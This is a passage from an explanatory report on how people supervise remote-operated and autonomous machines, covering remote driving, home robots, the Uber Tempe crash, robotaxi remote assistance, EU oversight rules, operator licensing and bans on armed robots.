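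The workstation must stay in one place while someone is driving from it. For cars and vans, it must show a view at least 210 degrees wide and 40 degrees high. It must also display the stopping distance, the vehicle's path and the current delay. The controls must convey brake pressure and steering resistance, and the driver can't turn off the sound from around the vehicle. These requirements restore some of what a driver would see, hear and feel in the car. Both the driver and any passengers have an emergency switch, which triggers the minimal-risk condition instead of just cutting the power.

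A monitoring system continuously checks that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves, the vehicle must stop safely. If the driver stops paying attention, the system first gives a warning. The driver also takes a breath test for alcohol before each shift.

Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years without a break, and work for the vehicle's registered keeper. Their training covers delay, video errors and the nausea that screens can cause. They may drive only one vehicle at a time, and both they and their equipment must be in Germany. The location requirement limits the delay from distance and presumably makes it easier to hold the driver to account.

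There is not yet enough accident data to judge whether these rules are strict enough. The ordinance requires keepers to commission independent research on safety and the effects on drivers, with yearly interim reports. The final report is due 36 months after a vehicle's registration, in December 2028 at the earliest.

### Home robots with remote operators

A remote operator can also control a robot in someone's home. The company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech press report, NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body. It works by itself by default, but the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic tasks alone. The NESS (2025) quotes 1X's website as offering a "1X Expert" for any chore the robot hasn't learned.

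The expert is a company employee in the United States who wears a virtual reality headset. The owner must schedule the session and then admit the expert by voice or phone. While someone is connected, the lights in place of the robot's ears change colour. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the owner can end a session at any time. The lights are useful because nobody can otherwise tell who is in control. When Tesla showed its Optimus robots serving drinks in October 2024, people were controlling some of the robots' actions, but Elon Musk did not mention this on stage.

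SMARTmania reports that owners can also control NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, using a headset and the app. From 20,000 kilometres away, light would take 200 milliseconds just to travel through the fibre and back. That is the longest delay Germany allows a remote driver without extra precautions.

1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Blurring people still leaves letters on a table visible, and the robot can't clean a bathroom it may not enter. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that early buyers have to agree that employees can see into their homes and control the robot. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's assurance that owners can opt out of having their data used to improve NEO. Both can be true, because an operator has to see the room to do a chore even if the company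 doesn't later use the recording for training. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) doesn't settle what buyers must accept, because it covers visitors to the website and doesn't mention the robot's cameras or operators.

Consent to data collection may not protect people from misuse. In 2020, test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum took pictures in the homes of people who had consented. Contract workers in Venezuela who labelled the images shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed online groups.

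Less information is available about physical limits. 1X blocked cooking at first, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says NEO can't pick up things that are too heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. A finger on a newer hand can exert up to 45 newtons, according to company specifications reproduced in Humanoid.guide's *NEO Gets New Hands*. That is well below the 140 newtons that the industrial standard allows for sustained pressure on a hand. But the 45-newton figure describes what the hand can do, not a separate limit on what an operator may command, and the industrial limit may be too high for a child.

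The robot can also hurt someone by falling. In one of the first press trials, NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, with a person controlling every movement. A fall would release about 235 joules, half as much as a fall by a 60-kilogram humanoid. A soft cover would spread some of the force, but the operator can't prevent a fall if the robot loses its balance faster than the picture reaches the headset.

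Supporters compare remote operators to the cleaners and electricians people already let into their homes. The comparison works fairly well for privacy if the company vets its staff, but less well for physical safety, because a cleaner can feel a toddler bump into their leg and stop at once. The protections 1X describes mostly cover who may connect and what they may see. Germany's rules for remote drivers also cover signal delay, the driver's attention and alcohol use, and what the vehicle must do when the link fails. A robot walking around a kitchen raises the same problems at lower speed.

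## One person supervising machines that move by themselves

A person who steers a robot from a distance can steer only one at a time. In supervisory control, the machine moves by itself while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when something goes wrong. One supervisor can look after a fleet, which makes the arrangement attractive to companies. Supervisory control protects people only if the supervisor notices a problem in time, and people are bad at watching for rare problems.

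### Approval, veto and monitoring

A supervisor may have to approve each action, may be able to veto an action the machine has announced, or may only monitor the machine and step in if necessary. For example, a driverless luggage tug at an airport may have to cross a path that staff use. If the supervisor must approve each crossing, the tug stops at the edge and waits until the supervisor presses a button. If the supervisor has a veto, the tug signals that it will cross in ten seconds and goes unless the supervisor objects. If the supervisor only monitors, the tug crosses whenever its software finds the path clear, and the supervisor watches a screen and can stop it.

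The same test applies to all these arrangements:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Requiring a person's approval usually works because the tug stands still while the person thinks. It fails when waiting is dangerous, such as when the tug has stopped in front of a taxiing aircraft. It also weakens with habit, since someone who has approved 500 safe crossings may approve the next one without looking.

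Under a veto, the supervisor has only the announced delay in which to stop the tug. If the supervisor needs four seconds to notice the message, three to study the picture and one to press the button, a ten-second delay is long enough but a five-second delay is too short. Because the tug crosses unless it is stopped, it will also cross if the supervisor has left the room or the message never arrived.

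Monitoring is the hardest to get right because nothing alerts the supervisor to the problem. If the tug is moving at three metres per second and its software fails to detect a person nine metres ahead, it will hit them in three seconds. The supervisor has to notice a possible mistake, decide that it is one and stop the tug early enough for it to brake.

### Ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what goes wrong when people monitor automatic machinery, mainly in the control rooms of industrial plants. Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that designers automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. She also observed that they install a computer because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly.

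Skills also fade without practice. An operator who has only watched for a long time may overcorrect when they take over, and they have to take over when something is wrong and the job is harder than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

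She also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Her source was Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who in the 1940s had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one jump in six during the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge's claim is stronger than this decline supports. But the jumps came every few minutes, whereas a good robot may run for months without a dangerous fault.

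More reliable machines can be harder to supervise, because people are less likely to notice a failure in a system that seldom fails. Making supervisors keep a log does not solve this because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm works better, although somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists too often treat human variability as a liability, even though few of their usual solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. This is fair, but people need time to adapt. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, for failures that develop within a few seconds. She thought the plant should not be built if nobody could provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

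### How long people take to resume control

Most measurements of how quickly people take over come from driving experiments, many of them in simulators. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels nearly 38 metres in that time. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer.

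Drivers who quickly take back control of an automated car do not always do it well. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but they braked more and checked the next lane less. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let drivers resume control without any urgency, some took nearly 26 seconds. At 70 miles per hour (about 113 kilometres per hour), a car travels about 800 metres in that time.

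Supervisors probably perform worse in practice than in these experiments. The participants knew researchers were studying them, and in most cases a sound or a light signalled when to take over. The average takeover time is also the wrong basis for a safety limit, because if half the supervisors need longer than the time available, the safeguard fails half the time.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo, while Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*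 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
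| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second delay on braking began |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded, and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, or 63 kilometres per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

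The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The system gave no warning during the delay. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, even though braking harder would have made the impact less severe. The design therefore relied on Vasquez to recognise the emergency by herself. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to prevent it.

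The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its emergency braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the car also stopped or slowed a great deal in tests on a closed course.

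Vasquez had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. Her phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. When she looked up, she had about one second to respond. NTSB investigators found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided her or hit her more slowly.

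The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, paying too little attention to a machine because it usually works. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber originally put a second employee in each car to record unusual events, but removed that person about five months before the crash to run more cars. Managers rarely reviewed the recordings from cameras facing the drivers, but when they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones.

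The investigators listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. They also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It removed the one-second delay and limited the cars to 25 miles per hour. A new camera system alerted the driver and a manager if the driver looked away for several seconds.

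### Whether supervisors take the blame

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable (Polk, 2019). She had reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with the company. She gave no reasons for the decision in her letter, but she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona law journal article.

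Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, her lawyers said the programme was playing on one phone while she was looking at work messages on another. They argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

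*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over it, and that this protects the system's reputation.

Her account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station supports the claim well. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The operators had acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room, though newspapers blamed human error.

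The Tempe crash fits Elish's claim less well, because Vasquez could see the road and could probably have prevented the death by watching it. But two to four seconds is close to the average takeover time in experiments where drivers get a warning, so some attentive drivers might still have hit Herzberg. Elish's claim is more convincing as a description of who was punished. Uber's managers and engineers had made driver inattention both more likely and more dangerous, yet only the driver faced criminal charges. The accident investigators also criticized the company, so the blame fell on one person mainly in the criminal courts.

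### How many robots one person can supervise

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed a simple estimate in the early 2000s. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it before leaving it alone again. The number of robots one person can handle is called the fan-out:

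fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can run for 120 seconds after 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120 / 20 + 1, or 7. While one robot works by itself for 120 seconds, the supervisor can attend to six others for 20 seconds each before returning to the first.

The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that the robots need help one at a time and that the supervisor can switch between them instantly. If the supervisor needs ten extra seconds to understand what each robot is doing, the interaction time rises to 30 seconds and the fan-out falls to 5.

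Real requests are also irregular. Suppose 20 robots each ask for help three times an hour, and each request takes one minute. Together they need 60 minutes of attention every hour, so if two requests arrive at once and a queue forms, the supervisor has no spare time to clear it. The table shows how the wait grows if requests arrive at random.

| Robots | Share of the hour the supervisor is busy | Average wait before the supervisor responds |
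|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 15 | 75% | 1.5 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing |

The waits in practice would be somewhat shorter, since a robot that is already waiting doesn't send another request. The calculation still shows why a fleet needs spare supervisors and why its robots must be able to wait safely. Waiting 90 seconds is harmless for a warehouse truck in a side aisle, but not for a car stopped on a railway crossing.

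### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, rely on this kind of help. A remote assistant usually just answers a question or suggests what to do, rather than driving the car remotely. If a robotaxi stops behind a lorry, the assistant might need to say whether the lorry is parked or waiting in traffic. If the answer is "parked", the car's software plans a way round and continues to watch for pedestrians. A slow answer holds up traffic, but the car can still brake by itself.

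Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, says its remote assistants advise the cars and do not drive them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Waymo (2026) said that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

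That month Edward Markey, a US senator, wrote to seven companies about these assistants. At a hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's assistants worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Markey's office, gives the companies' answers. Waymo was the only company to use assistants abroad. Those assistants made up half its remote assistance workforce and needed a local driving licence but not an American one.

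All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help, but Waymo's figures set an upper limit on the help its cars receive. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides, so the assistants can spend at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average. The true figure must be lower, because cars would face long queues for help if the assistants had no spare time. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of the rival company Cruise, said that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

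An average doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to an assistant for confirmation. So many requests arrived at the same time that answers came late, and cars stopped in junctions and added to the congestion.

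Senator Markey's office found that the average delay in each direction between car and remote assistant ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American assistants and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility's worst case was 500, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's office treats these differences as a serious safety risk. When a car can wait for advice, they probably matter less than the time a person needs to understand the scene. An assistant who takes five seconds to understand it adds 20 times as much delay as a 250-millisecond link.

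Delay matters more when the assistant can drive. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels more than two metres in half a second.

The companies also assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a case from early 2026 casts doubt on this. Senator Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car's software can check whether a suggested path is clear, but when it asks for help because it cannot interpret a scene, it may have no good way to recognise a wrong answer. The software was also a weak point, since Waymo had already recalled it in December 2025 over cars passing stopped school buses.

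No federal standard governs how remote assistants work. Senator Markey's office (2026) said he would introduce a bill to set requirements for the assistants' location and qualifications, signal delay, and reporting. The reporting requirement would be particularly useful, because without it outsiders can't tell how much of a robotaxi's safety depends on people.

### What European law asks of supervisors

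Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They should also remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

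An amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Article 14 does not cover every robot. Cars, for example, come mainly under separate vehicle rules.

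Article 14 sets no maximum time for noticing or responding. A supervisor with a stop button, training and a clear view of the machine could still need six seconds to prevent an accident that happens in three. Knowing about automation complacency doesn't prevent it, and Uber's rule against phones didn't either.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is more specific about mobile machines that work by themselves, such as driverless trucks and farm vehicles. It defines supervision as remote and not permanent, so the supervisor may not always be watching. The machine must carry out its essential safety functions without constant help from an operator. It must also alert the supervisor to current or imminent dangerous situations and give a complete and accurate view of what it is doing.

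The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are operating. The machine must not be able to run if the supervisory function is switched off.

This is close to what Bainbridge recommended, because automatic safeguards deal with the fast hazards and the person deals with the slow ones. Some local authorities go further and require a supervisor on site. But a working supervisory function doesn't ensure that the supervisor is paying attention. Germany requires a system that checks whether a remote driver is attentive, but the Machinery Regulation doesn't require one for someone supervising a driverless tractor from an office.

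## Licences and permits for operators

An operator licence is official permission for a person or organisation to operate a class of machine, and an authority can withdraw it. The licence lets the authority check for problems before the machine starts work. For example, a supervisor may have a working stop button and a good view of the machine but no training, or far too many machines to watch.

### How a licence can prevent injuries

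Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels by drone. The authority can refuse it a licence if its managers have a record of ignoring safety rules. It can also require staff to learn what to do when the radio link drops, forbid flights over school playgrounds, and inspect the maintenance records. Because the company can't trade without its licence, it has a reason to behave well between inspections.

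Screening alone reduces accidents less than one might expect. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 50 of them are dangerous operators who each have a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident in a year. The other 950 each have a 1 per cent chance. Without a test, the whole group would cause 14.5 accidents a year on average, and the safer 950 would cause 9.5 of them. A test that fails 80 per cent of the dangerous applicants and 10 per cent of the others lowers the accident rate per operator by about a quarter. It also turns away 95 fairly safe people to stop 40 dangerous ones.

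Conditions of use apply to every licensed operator, good or bad, but operators can ignore them unless equipment enforces them. For example, an authority can tell drone pilots to keep away from an airport, but it can also require drones that will not take off there.

What an authority can check depends on what it licenses.

| What the authority approves | What it can check | Example | What can still go wrong |
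|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Knowledge and skill | Drone pilot | The employer provides poor equipment or too little time |
| An organisation | Management, finances, staffing and procedures | Robotaxi company | The person on shift isn't paying attention |
| A type of machine | Design and test results | Delivery robot for French roads | Somebody uses it in an unsuitable place |
| A use at a particular place | Layout, supervision and emergency plans | Robot in a Californian restaurant | The machine has a hidden design fault |

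Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars before one of them killed Elaine Herzberg while Rafaela Vasquez, the only employee in the car, was supposed to be watching the road. A licence for Uber could have required a second employee, whereas a stricter test for Vasquez would still have left her alone in the car.

### Drone pilots

In the United States, anyone who flies a drone weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) for work needs a remote pilot certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. Applicants must be at least 16, pass a background check and score at least 70 per cent on a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about airspace, weather, loading, emergencies and the rules. There is no flying test, so a person can qualify without having flown a drone. Certificate holders take an online refresher course every two years. Hobby pilots only take a free online test,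 which lets them correct wrong answers as they go.

The European Union requires more of pilots as drones get heavier and fly closer to people. A pilot needs no test for a drone under 250 grams. Above that weight, pilots generally take an online course and a 40-question test. To fly a drone of up to 4 kilograms fairly near people not involved in the flight, they must also pass a second exam and practise flying. They organise this practice themselves and need only declare that they have done it. For riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight, the operator usually needs authorisation based on a risk assessment of that operation.

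Weight is a reasonable basis for these steps. At 15 metres per second, a 250-gram drone carries about 28 joules of kinetic energy and a 4-kilogram drone carries 450. But a written exam is a weak test of the skill a pilot needs when a gust pushes a drone towards a crowd.

### Forklifts, cranes and surgical robots

American forklift drivers do not need a government licence. Their employer must train them, watch them drive and certify that they are competent, then evaluate them again at least every three years. They also need refresher training after an accident or near miss, or when they switch to a different type of truck.

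Crane operators on American construction sites are assessed more independently. Most must pass written and practical tests set by an accredited outside body, or hold a state or city licence. The certificate lasts up to five years. Employers must also assess operators on the crane they will use, since someone who can handle a small mobile crane may be dangerous in a tower crane.

The FDA decides whether a manufacturer may sell a surgical robot, but it doesn't license surgeons to use it. Each hospital decides which of its surgeons may operate with the robot. Typically, a surgeon completes online lessons, practises on a simulator and on animal tissue, and then performs a few operations while an experienced colleague watches. Hospitals differ in how many supervised operations they require.

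A few supervised operations may not be enough to prepare a surgeon to use a robot unsupervised. In 2008 a surgeon in Washington State removed a man's prostate with a da Vinci robot after two supervised operations. The manufacturer advised surgeons to start with slimmer patients, but this patient was severely overweight, and he suffered serious complications. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon, partly because the hospital decides who may use the robot.

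The hospital also earns money from robotic operations, just as a warehouse benefits from having another forklift driver on shift. Outside examiners, like those who test crane operators, don't have this conflict of interest, but they see each operator for an hour or two, while a hospital can watch its surgeons for years.

### Licensing the company

When one person supervises dozens of machines, public safety depends only partly on that person's skill. It also depends on managers, who decide how many machines each supervisor handles, when to install software updates and whether to investigate near misses. Some newer laws therefore license the company.

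Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company needs a licence to run journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. The Act calls such a company a no-user-in-charge operator. To get a licence, the company must be of good repute and good financial standing, and be capable of doing the job competently. It must detect problems during a journey and respond to them. The vehicle needs a separate authorisation, which makes an organisation, often the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how it drives. A single company can hold both roles. If two companies hold them and a car stops on a level crossing, one is responsible for the software that stopped it and the other for getting it moving.

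The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In the meantime it can issue permits for robotaxi services, which can last up to five years, and it began accepting applications in May 2026. electrive (2026) reported that Waymo, Uber and Wayve were among the companies that wanted to run services in Britain, and that Waymo aimed to start in London that year. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, so a city can object to a service even when the national government is satisfied with the car.

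In the United States, the FAA has proposed a similar change for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) explains that companies have needed case-by-case exemptions for these flights. The proposed rule, Part 108, would replace the exemptions with standard requirements and cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). Companies with smaller fleets doing lower-risk work could fly under a permit. Others would need a certificate, which requires a formal system for finding and reducing risks.

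The company would appoint an operations supervisor, who is responsible for safety overall, and flight coordinators, who watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate, but the company would have to train them and make sure they are competent. This arrangement suits drones that mostly fly themselves, because an exam on weather and airspace doesn't show whether the company maintains its batteries. But it removes the independent check on the person who has to act when a drone goes wrong, at a time when each person is likely to be watching more drones.

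Under the proposal, aircraft that carry people but do not broadcast their position would also sometimes have to yield to drones, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. This would not apply near airports or over the most densely populated areas. FAA guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft and avoid it, and a light aircraft at 50 metres per second covers 625 metres in that time. A small delivery drone is very hard to see from that distance. Licensing the drone company therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent a collision if the rule relied on the other pilot to see the drone.

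The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, almost a year late, and asked for more comments on these questions in January 2026. The final rule was still not out at the beginning of December 2026. AVweb reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had been examining it since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December.

### Approving machines, streets and restaurants

France separates approval of a machine from permission to use it in a particular place. Journal de l'Économie reported that an order published on 7 August 2026 allows manufacturers to seek approval for delivery robots that drive on the road. The robots may be up to 4 metres long and 2 metres wide and carry up to 1,000 kilograms, so they are closer in size to small vans than to the small robots that use pavements elsewhere. A person supervises them remotely, and local authorities choose their zones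 and routes.

It makes sense to divide this work between national and local authorities, because a national laboratory can test the brakes once for the whole country, while local officials know which streets are full of schoolchildren at four o'clock. A remote supervisor has the same limits on attention and reaction time as any other supervisor, so choosing a quiet route may reduce the danger more than giving the supervisor another screen.

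San Mateo County in California regulates individual robots in individual businesses. Ray Mueller, the elected county supervisor who proposed the rules, was concerned about battery fires and robots replacing workers (Cartwright, *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*, 2026). The county board unanimously passed a resolution in August (KGO-TV, *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution*, 2026), and an ordinance took effect on 29 October 2026.

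*The Future Is Here!* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis, lists the requirements. A business that serves the public needs a one-year permit for each robot and each location. It must provide outside safety audits, records of incidents and malfunctions, and plans for insurance, battery safety, keeping walkways clear and shutting the robot down by hand. At least one trained supervisor must be on the premises whenever a robot is working in an area open to customers.

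If the business knows or has reason to believe that a robot has harmed a person or animal, it must stop using the robot immediately and report the incident within five business days. It must also keep a public log of complaints. Breaking the rules can lead to fines or loss of the permit, according to the National Law Review.

Manual shutdown and a nearby supervisor help if a wheeled robot pins a customer's foot against a counter. They help less with a humanoid robot, which may fall when it loses power, and a supervisor on the premises could still be in the kitchen when the robot trips in the dining room. A stronger permit condition would be a minimum distance between customers and any robot that needs power to stay upright.

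The county's definition covers any untethered, at least partly autonomous machine that "mimics, replaces, or supplements human movement or activity", which could include a floor-cleaning robot as well as a humanoid waiter. The ordinance excludes robots on fixed paths, small toys and robots used only in private homes. It also does not apply in the county's cities, where most residents live.

Glendale, near Los Angeles, uses contracts to control delivery robots. Butcher, in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*, reports that the council approved a one-year trial for two companies with 30 robots each. The city can cancel the agreements on 30 days' notice without having to show wrongdoing. This gives it more power over the companies than a permit that it could revoke only after proving a violation. But 30 days is a long time to leave a dangerous robot on the pavement, so the city would need a separate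 way to stop the robots immediately.

The United Arab Emirates has gone further in monitoring driverless vehicles after approval. Under Dubai's rules of November 2025, described in a legal briefing on Mondaq, a vehicle must pass tests in the local climate even if it has passed road trials elsewhere. Heat and dust can affect sensors and batteries, so it is sensible not to rely only on trials from cooler countries. Operators must stay within approved lanes and zones, regain control without delay after a malfunction, and keep electronic records that they may not alter or delete without permission.

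Abu Dhabi issued its first two permits for commercial driverless vehicles in the same month. Its transport authority tracks the vehicles live on a platform that logs incidents and violations. Ras Al Khaimah passed a law in January 2026 that also requires continuous monitoring, and requires vehicles to switch automatically to a safe mode when they can't continue by themselves.

### Banning armed robots

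Lawmakers would rather ban some dangerous uses of robots than license them. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would criminalise making, selling, possessing or operating a robot fitted with a weapon. A first offence would carry 18 months to five years in custody. The bill would also ban using a robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain someone, with lower penalties for a first offence.

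The armed forces and defence companies working within their military contracts would be exempt. The state attorney general could grant other waivers, for instance for entertainment. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They would need a warrant wherever an officer would need one to enter, and would have to report each use in a quarterly filing.

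The bill defines a weapon as a device designed to threaten, injure, incapacitate or kill. This includes guns and chemical sprays but probably not a kitchen knife or a brick dropped from a drone, although other criminal laws would still apply if someone used these to attack a person. The narrow definition excludes ordinary robots with sharp tools.

The state House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, and companies including Boston Dynamics supported the Senate's companion bill, according to a briefing on Mondaq. The House bill went to the Senate's budget committee on 21 May 2026, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

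In July the Senate put a similar ban into a large economic development bill, according to a press release in Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The two chambers had passed different versions, so a committee of members from both had to agree on a final text. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported in mid-November that the committee had not finished and that lawmakers had until 5 January 2027 to vote on a compromise. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the second half of November (Katzen, *Beacon Hill Roll Call*, 2026; Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27*, 2026), so the ban was not yet law at the end of that month.

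The ban could be dropped again. Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I* records that the Massachusetts Senate approved a similar ban in 2024. Hoodline's *beacon hill moves to pull the plug on armed robots* (2026) reports that negotiators removed it from the final bill. California's legislature also passed a bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would restrict police too much.

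### Evidence that certification reduces accidents

California began requiring crane operators to have a certificate in June 2005. Supporters of certification cite the state workplace safety agency's count of 10 crane deaths in the three years before the change and 2 in the three years after. If the risk had stayed the same, two or fewer of the 12 deaths would fall in the later period only about 2 per cent of the time. The decline was therefore probably real, but certification may not have caused all of it. Home building in California slumped from 2006, which meant less work for cranes. The count also does not include states that kept their old rules for comparison.

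Harvey Cohen and Roger Jensen ran a more careful study of forklift drivers in 1984. They watched drivers in two warehouses before and after safety training and recorded errors such as failing to look behind when reversing. Trained drivers made fewer errors, and the improvement was still there months later. This is good evidence that training changes how people drive, but the study didn't measure accidents. To justify tightening its forklift training rule in 1998, OSHA predicted that the change would prevent about 11 deaths and 9,400 injuries a year.

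The best experiments on operator training come from surgery. In 2002 Neal Seymour and colleagues randomly assigned 16 trainee surgeons to normal training, either alone or with added practice on a simulator until they matched experts. Each trainee then separated a patient's gallbladder from the liver, and reviewers who did not know who had used the simulator counted the mistakes on video. The simulator group made an average of 1.2 errors, compared with 7.4 for the others, and worked 29 per cent faster.

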